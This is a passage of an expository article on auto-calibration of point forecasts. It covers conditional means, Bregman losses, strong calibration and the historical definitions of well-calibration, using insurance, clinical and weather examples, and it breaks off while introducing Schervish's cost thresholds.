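# Auto-calibration of point forecasts: definition, origins, pricing interpretation and tests

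## Point forecasts and conditional averages

A point forecast is a single number that predicts an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, next year's inflation or the cost of the claims on a motor policy. It is auto-calibrated if, among all cases given the same forecast, the average outcome equals that forecast. Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, traces the idea to meteorologists' work on the reliability of probability forecasts. Insurers have since adopted it because, in a price list with this property, the premiums at each price level cover that level's claims on average. The condition requires only an average within a group, a rule for averaging in steps, and a family of error measures under which the average is the best forecast.

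### The target of a point forecast

Ziegel (2025) tells students in *Point predictions and elicitability* that "Give me your best point prediction" is usually not a well-defined task. The mean, the median and the most likely value of an uncertain quantity can differ widely, and each is best by some standard.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, uses a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show that the choice of error measure can change which forecaster ranks best. Each value is the square of a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, whose variance changes from day to day and averages 1 in the long run. A "statistician" knows the day's variance and forecasts it, which is the true mean of that day's value. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day and a "pessimist" 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, 5.07, against 7.61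 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has the lowest average absolute error, 0.96, against 0.97 for the statistician. If the absolute error is divided by the forecast, the optimist has the lowest average, 0.87, against 0.97 for the statistician.

The statistician has made no mistake, because absolute error is smallest, on average, for a forecast of the median, and the median of such a skewed quantity is only 0.455 times its mean. A forecaster therefore has to know the target in advance. In the theory of auto-calibration treated below, the target is always the mean.

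A probability is also a forecast of a mean. Let Y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The mean of Y is the probability of rain, since it equals 1 times that probability plus 0 times the probability of a dry day. On 1 September 2025 the Swiss weather service forecast 19.5°C and a 3% chance of rain for the resort of Anzère six days later. People call the 3% a probabilistic forecast because it describes the whole distribution of a yes/no outcome, but Ziegel (2025) points out in *Calibration of predictions* that it is also a point forecast of a conditional mean. A mean need not be a possible value of the variable, so it can be 0.03 even though Y is always 0 or 1.

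### Averages among cases with the same forecast

A single forecast and outcome reveal very little about a forecasting method, so the theory is about a population of cases. A case drawn at random, such as one policy from a portfolio or one day from a long record, has features Z (the driver's age, the type of car), a forecast X that some rule computes from Z, and an outcome Y. Before the draw, both X and Y are uncertain, so both are random variables, and the pair (X, Y) has a joint distribution. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, interprets the probabilities as describing a random selection of policies from a population. Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, use the same set-up for economic forecasts made over time, provided the joint distribution of forecast and outcome stays the same from one date to the next.

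The rule stays fixed. Fitting a statistical model to different data would have produced a different model, but the question is whether this one gives good forecasts for new cases.

Now gather all the cases whose forecast is x and average their outcomes. The result is the conditional expectation of Y given X = x, which the formulas below write as m(x) or E[Y | X = x]. If X takes only a few values, each with positive probability, then

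m(x) = E[Y · 1{X = x}] / P(X = x),

where 1{X = x} is 1 for cases with forecast x and 0 for the others. The expression E[Y | X], with no particular value filled in, stands for m(X): the group average that belongs to whichever case comes up in the draw. It is a random variable, since different draws land in different groups.

With a continuous forecast the formula breaks down. If X can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it equals 0.3 exactly is zero, and the fraction becomes zero over zero. Probability theory gets round the difficulty by looking at totals over ranges of forecasts. The function m has to satisfy

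E[Y · 1{X ∈ S}] = E[m(X) · 1{X ∈ S}]

for every (measurable) set S of forecast values. Take S to be the range from 0.25 to 0.35: the outcomes in that range must have the same expected total as the values of m. This requirement settles m almost completely, but not quite. Changing m(0.3) to 17 would alter no total, because the forecast 0.3 has probability zero.

For this reason, the definitions include the words "almost surely". The equation E[Y | X] = X holds almost surely if the set of forecast values where it fails has probability zero. If a forecast takes finitely many values, each with positive probability, the equation must hold at every one of them.

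### Averaging in two steps

Gatti gives an example with three types of case, which also shows what happens when groups merge. Half the population is type A, a quarter is type B and a quarter is type C.

| Type | Share of population | Average outcome of the type | Average after merging B and C | Average of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 1/4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 1/4 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

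The overall average is ½ · 2 + ¼ · 6 + ¼ · 10 = 5. It can also be computed in two steps. Types B and C are equally common, so their combined average is 8. Averaging that 8 with type A's 2, each with weight ½, again gives 5. The weights matter, since an unweighted average of 2, 6 and 10 would be 6.

This is the tower property. In symbols, E[E[Y | X]] = E[Y], and more generally

E[E[Y | Z] | X] = E[Y | X]

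whenever X is a function of Z. Averaging first within fine groups and then across them gives the same result as averaging within the large groups from the start. Actuaries rely on it daily. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, note that it lets an insurer estimate the expected claim across a portfolio by averaging the conditional means of the single policies.

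From left to right in the table, the groups get larger and the information gets coarser. Mathematicians define the information in Z, written σ(Z), as the collection of all sets for which knowing Z is enough to tell whether a case belongs. Someone who knows a case's type can tell whether it belongs to each of eight sets: no cases, A alone, B alone, C alone, the three pairs, and all cases. Someone who knows only whether the case is of type A can tell for four sets, and someone who knows nothing can tell for two, no cases and all cases.

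A forecast computed from features groups drivers at least as coarsely as the features do, and usually much more coarsely. A model may reduce dozens of facts about a driver to one number, and two very different drivers who get the same number fall in the same group. The average of 8 is correct for the merged group as a whole but wrong for both type B and type C.

An outcome therefore has many conditional means, one for each information set. In an example of Ziegel's, an event depends on two independent normal features with mean zero, Z₁ with variance 1 and Z₂ with variance 2. The event's probability given both features is Φ(Z₁ + Z₂), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose both features equal 1. A forecaster who sees both should then say Φ(2), about 98%. One who sees only Z₁ should say Φ(1/√3), about 72%, one who sees only Z₂ should say Φ(1/√2), about 76%, and one who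 sees neither should say 50%. All four have computed the right average, each over a different group. The four information sets can't all be ranked from coarse to fine, because Z₁ can't be worked out from Z₂, or Z₂ from Z₁.

### Losses that the mean minimises

A loss L(x, y) measures how bad the forecast x was for the outcome y. A loss is consistent for the mean if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true mean, and strictly consistent if every other forecast has a higher one. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean but absolute error is not, which causes the odd rankings in Gneiting's simulation.

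The general form goes by the name of Lev Bregman, who introduced it in 1967 for problems in convex optimisation, as *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) recounts. Take a convex function φ, one whose graph bends upwards or runs straight, and set

L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ'(x)(y − x).

The terms after φ(y) give the value, at the outcome y, of the tangent to φ at the forecast x. The loss is the height of the curve above that tangent at y. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero when the forecast equals the outcome.

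With φ(u) = u² the formula reduces to (y − x)², the squared error. With φ(u) = 2(u log u − u) it gives the Poisson deviance,

L(x, y) = 2(y log(y/x) + x − y),

a standard loss for counts such as the number of claims. (For y = 0 the first term counts as zero.) The two treat the same miss quite differently. A forecast of 2 followed by an outcome of 4 has a squared error of 4 and a Poisson deviance of about 1.55. A forecast of 100 followed by 102 again has a squared error of 4, but its Poisson deviance is only about 0.04.

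They agree all the same on what to forecast. Write μ for the mean of Y. Since φ'(x) does not depend on the outcome, taking expectations simply replaces y by μ in the last term, and Ziegel's short proof needs one subtraction:

E[L(x, Y)] − E[L(μ, Y)] = φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ'(x)(μ − x) = L(x, μ) ≥ 0.

The extra expected loss from forecasting x instead of μ is the Bregman loss between x and μ. It is never negative, and if φ is strictly convex (its graph has no straight segments), it is zero only at x = μ. For squared error, the expected loss is the variance of Y plus (x − μ)².

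The converse also holds under mild smoothness conditions. Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that the Bregman losses are the only consistent losses for the mean, and Gneiting restates this result within a general theory of point forecasts. Each convex φ therefore gives a legitimate loss for assessing forecasts of a mean, and the ranking of two imperfect forecasts may well depend on the choice of φ.

The argument carries over to groups. Let M = E[Y | information] be the conditional mean given some information set, and let W be any other forecast that uses the same information. According to *Bregman variation of semimartingales* (2024),

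E[L(W, Y)] = E[L(W, M)] + E[L(M, Y)].

The last term is the loss that remains even with the best use of the information, and the term before it is the extra loss from departing from the conditional mean. In the table above, if a forecaster can tell type A from the rest but still forecasts 5 for everyone, their mean squared error is ½ · (5 − 2)² + ½ · (5 − 8)² = 9 higher than if they forecast 2 and 8.

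### Population and sample

Everything so far concerns the true joint distribution of forecast and outcome, which nobody observes. In practice we have only a finite sample of past cases, and its averages vary by chance. Fissler and colleagues randomly split about 82,000 workers' compensation claims, using three quarters to fit models and one quarter to test them. The average claim cost was 13,001 in one part and 13,025 in the other, but the level that 90% of claims stay below differed more, at 18,558 in one and 20,346 in the other.

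Small groups make this worse. Among 100 independent policies that each have a 10% chance of a claim, the share with a claim has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so an observed 7% or 13% would not be unusual. If the forecast is continuous, each value may occur only once in the data, so the "group average" is a single outcome. Wüthrich built an artificial portfolio with known flaws and premiums between 800 and 1,200. The true average loss per unit of exposure is about 42 above the premium for premiums up to 1,000, and 25 below it for higher ones. These flaws are hard to see in a plot of individual losses against premiums because the plot is so noisy.

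The remedy is to pool cases with neighbouring forecasts. The population condition covers every set S of forecast values, typically uncountably many sets, but a sample can check only a few. Gatti warns that the result depends heavily on which sets the analyst picks. Data can therefore give strong evidence that a forecast violates the condition. Agreement in a few pooled groups is weaker evidence that the forecast satisfies it, because errors may cancel within a group or occur at forecast values with few cases.

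The cases used to check the forecasts should also be separate from those used to fit the model. For example, ordinary least squares with an intercept always makes the average forecast equal the average outcome on the training data, even if the model is poor.

### Notation

Authors in this field use different symbols for the same concepts. Fissler and colleagues write X for the features and m(X) for the forecast, while in Wüthrich's guide Z is the total loss on a policy and Π the premium per unit of exposure. The table sets a common notation.

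| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Outcome; 1 or 0 for a yes/no event |
| Z | Features of the case |
| X | Point forecast of the mean of Y, computed from Z |
| m(x) | Average outcome among cases with forecast x; as a function of x, the recalibration curve |
| F | A full predictive distribution for Y, where a forecaster issues one |
| V | Exposure: the length of time, or amount of risk, for which a policy is observed |
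| L(x, y) | Loss of forecast x when the outcome is y |
| φ | Convex function that generates a Bregman loss |

When policies have different exposures V, Y is the cost per unit of exposure and VY is the total cost. A policy that runs for half a year and produces a claim of 600 has V = 0.5 and Y = 1,200.

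## What auto-calibration requires

A point forecast X of an outcome Y is auto-calibrated if

E[Y | X] = X almost surely.

A model is auto-calibrated if its recalibration curve is m(x) = x. Suppose that a model forecasts a yearly claim cost of 300 for some motor policies, 450 for others and 700 for the rest. It is auto-calibrated if the average claim cost in each group equals the group's forecast. The condition doesn't limit how widely the costs of single policies vary around that average.

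### Two equivalent forms

Totals over sets of forecast values define the conditional average, so we can also write the condition in totals. X is auto-calibrated if and only if

E[Y · 1{X ∈ S}] = E[X · 1{X ∈ S}]

for every measurable set S of forecast values. The set S might be the single value 450, the range from 300 to 500, or two ranges far apart. Whatever the choice, forecasts and outcomes must have the same expected total over the cases that S picks out. If S contains all values, the equation becomes E[X] = E[Y], so an auto-calibrated forecast is also right on average over the whole population (global unbiasedness). Gatti describes such forecasts as unbiased both globally and locally, where "locally" covers only those parts of the population that forecast values can mark off.

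The other form uses weights in place of sets:

E[(Y − X) h(X)] = 0

for every function h for which this expectation exists. The function h gives each forecast value a weight, positive or negative, and the weighted errors must cancel on average whatever the weights. If h is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, the equation reduces to equal totals over S. To see that auto-calibration implies it for every other h as well, average first among cases with the same forecast. Within such a group h(X) is a constant, so

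E[(Y − X) h(X)] = E[(E[Y | X] − X) h(X)] = 0.

Statistical tests check the equation for only a few functions h, and a forecast can satisfy it for those without being auto-calibrated. With h(X) = 1, the equation is global unbiasedness. If it also holds for h(X) = X, the error Y − X is uncorrelated with the forecast, and the least-squares line of outcomes against forecasts has intercept 0 and slope 1. Economists have tested for this line since Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed the regression in 1969, and Krüger and Ziegel equate its null hypothesis with auto-calibration. That hypothesis is equivalent to auto-calibration only if the average outcome is a linear function of the forecast. For example, suppose forecasts of 100, 200 and 300 are equally common and have average outcomes of 110, 180 and 310. Forecasts and outcomes both average 200, and the line has intercept 0 and slope 1, but the forecast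 differs from the average outcome in all three groups.

### The prefix "auto"

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, introduced the term auto-calibration while commenting on a dispute about what calibration should mean. A calibrated forecast has to agree with a conditional distribution of the outcome, and the dispute was about what to condition on. A forecast that agrees with the distribution given everything the forecaster knew is the ideal forecast for that information. Tsyplakov calls a forecast auto-calibrated if it agrees with the distribution given only the forecast itself. That definition was for full predictive distributions, but Krüger and Ziegel explain the prefix in the same way for forecasts of a mean, where the forecast X is optimal relative to the information that X itself generates.

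"Optimal" has an exact sense here. Suppose someone knows only X and looks for a better forecast W = g(X), for instance by adding 10 to every forecast or by pulling high ones down. Under auto-calibration the conditional mean given X is X itself, so the decomposition of an expected Bregman loss L becomes

E[L(W, Y)] = E[L(W, X)] + E[L(X, Y)],

and the adjustment can only add to the loss. The reverse also holds. If a model's forecast of 300 goes to policies that cost 330 on average, replacing 300 by 330 lowers the mean squared error in that group by 900. A forecast is therefore auto-calibrated exactly when no adjustment that looks at the forecast alone can improve it, which is why Krüger and Ziegel write that one can use it "as is", with no bias correction.

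Auto-calibration is a weak form of optimality, because a forecaster can discard most of what they know before arriving at X and still satisfy the condition.

### Strong calibration and the three types of case

A forecast is strongly calibrated if it equals the true conditional mean given all the features, X = E[Y | Z]. Every strongly calibrated forecast is auto-calibrated, and the proof takes one line:

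E[Y | X] = E[E[Y | Z] | X] = E[X | X] = X.

The first step uses the tower property. The second replaces E[Y | Z] with X, by strong calibration. The last holds because X is constant among cases with the same forecast.

Gatti's example shows that the converse fails. It has three types, A, B and C, with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ and true means of 2, 6 and 10. One model forecasts 2 for type A and 8 for types B and C, and another forecasts 5 for everyone. The table gives the expected totals for each set of types, calculated by multiplying each type's share by its mean or forecast and adding the results.

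| Set of cases | Outcomes | Forecasts (2, 8, 8) | Forecasts (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| C | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| All | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who sees only the forecasts (2, 8, 8) can pick out type A, types B and C together, or everyone, and the totals agree in those three rows. No set of forecast values separates B from C, so their errors always cancel. With the forecasts (5, 5, 5), the only group is the whole population, where the totals also agree. Both models are therefore auto-calibrated, but neither is strongly calibrated.

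The example has exactly five auto-calibrated forecasts that depend on the type alone, one for each way of sorting three types into groups. Three are (2, 8, 8), (5, 5, 5) and the true means (2, 6, 10). The other two are (3⅓, 3⅓, 10), which merges A with B, and (4⅔, 6, 4⅔), which merges A with C. The last forecast ranks B above C although C has the highest mean, so auto-calibration does not guarantee a correct ranking.

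More generally, the conditional mean given any part of the information in Z, however small, is an auto-calibrated forecast by the tower property. All four forecasters in Ziegel's example with two normal features were therefore auto-calibrated.

*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich, 2025) points out that the two conditions are equivalent if the forecast ranks the true means correctly. Correct ranking here also covers ties, so two cases with the same forecast must have the same true mean. The true mean is then a function of X, all cases in a group share one true mean, and a forecast that equals the group average also equals that mean. The forecasts (2, 8, 8) violate the assumption because B and C have the same forecast but different true means. The two conditions are also equivalent if every combination of features gets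 its own forecast, since grouping by forecast is then the same as grouping by features.

### Conditioning on the forecast

A user of a forecast often sees little besides the number. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call a forecast calibrated if we can take it at face value. For a forecast X of the mean of an outcome Y, this means E[Y | X] = X. For example, if a calibrated forecast gives a patient a 25% risk of an event, then one in four of all patients with that forecast will have the event.

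Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) prove in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that treating patients whose auto-calibrated risk exceeds a threshold is never worse than treating everyone or treating no one. They measure the result by net benefit, which counts the treated patients who would have had the event and subtracts those treated needlessly, weighted according to the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, one patient rightly treated offsets four treated needlessly. Treating 100 patients with a risk of 25% then has a net benefit of 25 − 75/4 = 6.25. Treating 100 patients with a risk of 10% would have a net benefit of 10 − 90/4 = −12.5, so it is better to leave them untreated. Likewise, treatment has a positive net benefit in every group above the threshold and a negative one in every group below it. If the patients assigned a 25% risk really had an event rate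 of 10%, treating 100 of them would have a net benefit of −12.5 instead of 6.25.

An outsider judging a forecaster is in much the same position as the user. Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, gives the example of the Swedish central bank's inflation forecasts. An external examiner can't know everything the bank's staff knew, and so can't check whether they made the best use of it. Forecasters may also use obscure or irrelevant sources, such as sunspots or, in Rome, the behaviour of birds. The examiner can still compare forecasts with outcomes. If the examiner has no other information, the condition to check is auto-calibration. If the examiner also has information Ψ, it becomes the stricter condition E[Y | Ψ, X] = X. According to Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, auto-calibration is the strongest requirement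 that involves only forecasts and outcomes. Multicalibration goes further by also conditioning on features.

Averaging the outcomes among cases with the same features would test strong calibration, but there are rarely enough data. Van Calster and colleagues simulated patients with four predictors of three values each, giving 81 combinations. With 100 patients for validation, many combinations contained a single patient and so had an observed event rate of 0 or 1. Even when they fitted the correct type of model to 10,000 patients and validated it on 10,000 others, the event rates differed from the predicted risks in many combinations. Agreement was near perfect with 10 million patients at each stage. A continuous predictor such as blood pressure makes the test harder still, because there may be as many combinations as patients.

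They also doubt that anyone could build a strongly calibrated model. The model's assumed form would have to be exactly right, including every interaction and non-linear effect, and errors in measuring the predictors add a further obstacle. They place strong calibration in "utopia" and warn that pursuing it leads to needlessly complex models. Delong and colleagues likewise call it impossible to aim for in general. This argument is persuasive about confirming strong calibration, but refuting it is much easier, because one group of cases with the same features and a wrong average is enough, as type B shows. Giving up strong calibration also has a drawback, since in the medical simulations the true model had a higher net benefit than a model that the team had recalibrated to be right only on average at each predicted risk.

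Another of their simulations has a model with two coefficients too high and two too low. Its calibration curve lies on the diagonal, while the 81 combinations are scattered around it. Van Calster and colleagues present this as a case in which auto-calibration holds and strong calibration fails. But under the exact definition, if no other combination shares a combination's predicted risk, it forms its own group, and any distance from the diagonal breaks the condition. The curve is smooth because it averages over neighbouring risks, and the model satisfies this looser, pooled version of auto-calibration.

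### Sorting cases by outcome

Even a perfect model fails the reverse check, which groups cases by outcome and compares each group's average forecast, E[X | Y], with that outcome. Suppose that every case in Gatti's example costs either nothing or twice the mean of its type, each with probability ½, so that type A costs 0 or 4, type B 0 or 12, and type C 0 or 20. The forecasts (2, 6, 10) are the true means, and nobody who knows only the type can do better.

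| Outcome | Share of cases | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 12 | 1/8 | 6 |
| 20 | 1/8 | 10 |

An analyst who mistook this table for a calibration check would conclude that the model forecasts half the cost when there is one and 5 too much when there is none. Doubling every forecast would make the forecasts in the last three rows match the costs, but it would also raise the average forecast to 10, twice the average outcome.

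The same holds for yes/no outcomes. Suppose half of a population has a risk of 10%, the other half has a risk of 30%, and the model forecasts these risks exactly. The average forecast is then (0.5 · 0.1² + 0.5 · 0.3²)/0.2 = 25% among people who have the event and 18.75% among the rest. These averages are far from 100% and 0%, as they should be when the forecasts equal the true risks.

The reason is that large outcomes are partly a matter of bad luck, which a forecast made beforehand can't include. How strong the effect is follows from the weighted form of the condition. With h(X) = X and global unbiasedness, the covariance of X and Y equals the variance of X, so the least-squares line of forecasts against outcomes has slope Var(X)/Var(Y). In the table above this is 11/47, or about 0.23. For E[X | Y] = Y the slope would have to be 1. In fact (for finite variances) a forecast can satisfy both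 conditions only if it is never wrong. Auto-calibration gives E[XY] = E[X²], the reversed condition gives E[XY] = E[Y²], and together they make

E[(Y − X)²] = E[Y²] − 2E[XY] + E[X²] = 0.

Many people select cases by outcome without noticing, although few would explicitly test E[X | Y]. Anyone who looks up the forecasts for the year's fifty largest claims will find them too low, even if the model is the best possible one.

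### Names for the same condition

Auto-calibration has several names, and some of them refer to different conditions in different papers. For yes/no outcomes, the older literature uses "well-calibration", and "reliability" is another common term. Gatti also lists "mean-calibration" and "moderate calibration" as synonyms of auto-calibration.

Van Calster and colleagues call auto-calibration "moderate calibration" and place it in a ranking of four conditions from weakest to strongest. In their ranking, however, "mean calibration" is the weakest condition and only compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. A model that meets it may be wrong at every forecast value. Weak calibration lies between mean and moderate calibration, and requires a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk to have intercept 0 and slope 1. Like the straight-line check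 on forecasts of 100, 200 and 300, it can hold even when forecasts are wrong at individual values.

The word "calibrated" on its own is also ambiguous. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* uses it to mean auto-calibrated, while Delong and colleagues reserve it for strong calibration.

| Condition | Names in use |
|---|---|
| E[X] = E[Y] | Global unbiasedness; calibration-in-the-large; "mean calibration" in medical statistics |
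| E[Y \| X] = X | Auto-calibration; mean-calibration; moderate calibration; conditional T-calibration for the mean; absence of conditional bias; well-calibration or reliability for yes/no outcomes |
| X = E[Y \| Z] | Strong calibration; individual calibration; sometimes just "calibration" |

Auto-calibration can be written as E[Y − X | X] = 0 and described as "absence of conditional bias". This description is clear only with the addition that the bias is conditional on the forecast X, because every imperfect auto-calibrated forecast is biased conditional on the outcome Y.

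Gneiting and Resin generalize auto-calibration to conditional T-calibration, where T is the feature of the distribution that the forecast targets, such as the mean, the median or another quantile. A forecast is conditionally T-calibrated if, among cases with the same forecast, T of the outcomes equals that forecast. When T is the mean, this is auto-calibration.

For other targets, such as the variance, even a correct forecast can fail auto-calibration. Gneiting and Resin use an example in which the outcome is normal with variance 1 around a mean that itself varies from case to case with variance 1. A forecaster who knows the mean states the right distribution every time, so the stated variance is always 1. Grouping cases by stated variance therefore puts them all in one group, and the outcomes in that group have a variance of 2.

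The mean does not have this problem because an average of averages is itself an average. If a full predictive distribution F is auto-calibrated in Tsyplakov's original sense, its mean is an auto-calibrated point forecast. The converse does not hold, because a forecaster can have the right mean at every forecast value and still state too narrow a spread.

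## Schervish's well-calibration and its predecessors

For a yes/no outcome, the auto-calibration condition becomes

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = x

for (almost) every forecast value x, and statisticians call it well-calibration. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, credit the statistician Mark Schervish with introducing this "early version of auto-calibration" to statistics. The paper they have in mind is *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). But meteorologists had worked with the condition since the 1960s at the latest, and statisticians had defined it under the same name by the early 1980s. Schervish's main contribution was a link between the scores that people use to judge probability forecasts and the decisions that people base on them.

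### Weather forecasts

Weather services needed a way to check statements such as "the chance of rain is 30%". Lai, Gross and Shen (2012) describe the difficulty: a direct check would compare the forecast probabilities with the actual ones, which nobody knows. Meteorologists therefore grouped days by forecast and counted how often it rained. Irwin Bross had written about judging such forecasts in 1953, and in 1963 Frederick Sanders split the standard error measure into two parts, apparently for the first time. That measure is the Brier score, the average of (X − Y)², which Glenn Brier had proposed in 1950. For forecasts rounded to a few values, such as tenths, the split is

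average of (X − Y)² = average of (X − m(X))² + average of m(X)(1 − m(X)),

where m(x) is the share of rainy days among days with forecast x. Suppose it rains on 40 of 100 days with a forecast of 70%. The Brier score for these days is 0.33. Of this, 0.09 comes from the gap between 70% and 40%, and 0.24 from the mixture of rainy and dry days in the group. A forecaster who had said 40% on the same days would have removed the first part but not the second.

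Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in 1977 that experienced weather forecasters were generally well calibrated. Weather forecasting is unusually favourable to good calibration because the same kind of event recurs every day and the forecaster soon learns the outcome. Other studies from the same year found people whose probabilities were poorly calibrated.

### Dawid's infinite sequence

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defined calibration for a single, conceptually infinite sequence of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which they gave a chance of rain close to 30%, and the frequencies match at the other forecast values too. The definition involves no "true" probability of rain on a given day, and conditions need not stay constant from one day to the next.

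Dawid then asked how well calibrated forecasters should expect to be. Dawid's theorem concerns a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can combine bets the forecaster considers fair into a certain loss for the forecaster. Each day the forecaster gives the probability X of rain tomorrow, using everything known so far, including all past outcomes. Someone else selects test days by any rule that uses only information available when the forecast was made. The rule might select days with a forecast near 30%, all Mondays, or every day that follows a rainy one. If the rule selects infinitely many days, the coherent forecaster must assign probability 1 to the gap between the share of rainy days and the average forecast in the test set shrinking to zero.

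The proof adds up the forecast errors. Given what the forecaster knows the day before, the error Y − X has an expected value of zero. Divide the error on the first test day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3 and so on, and keep a running total. The total is a martingale, which means that its expected next value is always its current value. Since the variance of a yes/no outcome is never more than ¼, the variance of the total is never more than

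¼ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24,

or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance settles down to a limit with probability 1, and it follows by a standard lemma that the ordinary average of the errors goes to zero. The rule for choosing test days must not look at the outcomes, because someone who picked only dry days could make the share of rainy days zero whatever the forecasts had been.

Dawid considered this result destructive to the theory of coherence. Suppose that over many years 80% of daily maximum temperatures turn out higher than the forecaster's medians. A coherent forecaster treats "above the median" as a fair coin toss, independent of earlier tosses, and so assigned probability zero to a long-run share of 80%. For the same reason, the forecaster can't learn from the record that the medians are too low, and correcting them would be incoherent. Yet no sensible person is so sure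 of their own calibration. Dawid proposed treating one's own probabilities as provisional, like those of a statistical system that is modified or discarded when it fails.

In a published comment, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not this interpretation. He argued that a fully coherent forecaster would have to state in advance how they would respond to every possible observation and every future discovery in meteorology, which no human can do. He also pointed out that no finite record restricts a limit, so it is unclear what sequence of events should persuade forecasters that they are miscalibrated.

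Both agree that the theorem is about what forecasters believe. Kadane's example is a person who is sure it will rain on every odd day and no even day. This person is coherent and certain of being well calibrated, but will probably make a wrong forecast within a week.

Dawid's property is far more demanding than a check that groups days only by forecast, because the test days can be chosen freely. Suppose each day has the same weather as the day before with probability 80%, so that half of all days are rainy in the long run. A forecaster ignores this pattern and, after seeing r rainy days in n days, gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), so the forecasts approach 50%. The record looks perfect when days are grouped by forecast, but it rains on 80% of the days that follow a rainy day.

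### DeGroot and Fienberg's joint distribution

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, gave the definition closest to auto-calibration. They describe a forecaster by how often each forecast x occurs and by the conditional probability of rain given that forecast. The forecaster is well calibrated if that probability equals x for every x that occurs. For a yes/no outcome Y and forecast X, this condition is E[Y | X] = X, which is a property of the joint distribution of forecast and outcome.

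The probabilities in this definition can be interpreted as limits in an infinite sequence of days, relative frequencies in a finite record, or the subjective probabilities of an observer comparing forecasters. DeGroot and Fienberg chose the observer's probabilities, although they sometimes use the language of long-run frequencies. In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (1987), DeGroot went further and called an expert well calibrated if you would adopt the expert's probability unchanged as your own. On this reading, two clients can disagree about whether the same expert is well calibrated without either being mistaken. In *The calibration question* (1984), Frank Lad also rejected limiting frequencies as irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event.

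A joint distribution describes one case drawn at random, while Dawid's definition describes an ordered sequence of days. If the cases are independent draws from the same joint distribution, and the forecast is well calibrated under that distribution, then by the law of large numbers the sequence is well calibrated with probability 1. The reverse inference is less certain, because a sequence can have the right long-run frequencies even if no fixed distribution produced it, and changing the first million days would not alter those frequencies. To apply past results to next year's policies, an insurer therefore needs both a calibrated record and an assumption about how the two are related.

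Well-calibrated forecasters range from one who always gives the long-run frequency of rain to one who is never wrong. DeGroot and Fienberg introduced refinement to rank them. One well-calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if we can imitate the second's forecasts by adding random noise to the first's.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on half of all days and 90% on the other half, another gives 30% and 70% equally often, and both are well calibrated. When the first says 10%, we report 30% with probability ¾ and 70% with probability ¼. When the first says 90%, we report 70% with probability ¾ and 30% with probability ¼. Of the days on which we report 30%, three quarters had an original forecast of 10% and one quarter had 90%, so the chance of rain on those days is ¾ · 0.1 + ¼ · 0.9 = 0.3. Our reports are well calibrated and have the same distribution as the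 30/70 forecasts, so the 10/90 forecaster is more refined. Anyone who could see only one of the two forecasts should prefer the 10/90 one, whatever decision they face.

The 30/70 forecaster may still know something useful. DeGroot gives an example of two experts who each forecast either ¼ or ¾. Each expert is well calibrated, but their two forecasts together determine the outcome exactly.

| First expert | Second expert | Probability of this pair | Event occurs |
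|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | ¼ | 1/16 | always |
| ¼ | ¾ | 3/16 | never |
| ¾ | ¼ | 3/16 | never |
| ¾ | ¾ | 9/16 | always |

When the first expert says ¼, the event occurs with probability (1/16)/(1/16 + 3/16) = ¼, as calibration requires. But someone who hears both experts say ¼ can be certain that the event will happen. A client can therefore take a calibrated forecast at face value only if they have no other relevant information.

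Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an uncalibrated one. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and one forecaster is always certain and right while another always says 50%. Their average is 75% before rain and 25% before dry weather, but it always rains when the average is 75% and never when it is 25%.

### Schervish's cost thresholds

Refinement compares only well-calibrated forecasters, and it leaves many pairs of them unranked. Scores such as Brier's rank all forecasters, but there are infinitely many such scores and they can disagree. Schervish connected the scores to the losses from acting on a forecast. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains the method through a slightly less general version of the theorem.

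Alice has to decide whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, her loss is 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, her loss is 2 with the umbrella, which is a nuisance to carry, and 0 without it. When her probability of rain is x, taking the umbrella has an expected loss of x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x, and leaving it at home has an expected loss of 4x. She should take it if x is above 2/5.

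Rain costs her at least 1 whatever she does, so that part of the loss has no bearing on the decision. After subtracting it, she loses 3 if she gets caught without the umbrella and 2 if she carries it for nothing. Dividing both by their sum, 5, gives losses of 3/5 and 2/5. Any choice between two actions that depends on one yes/no event reduces to the same form, with a threshold q between 0 and 1:

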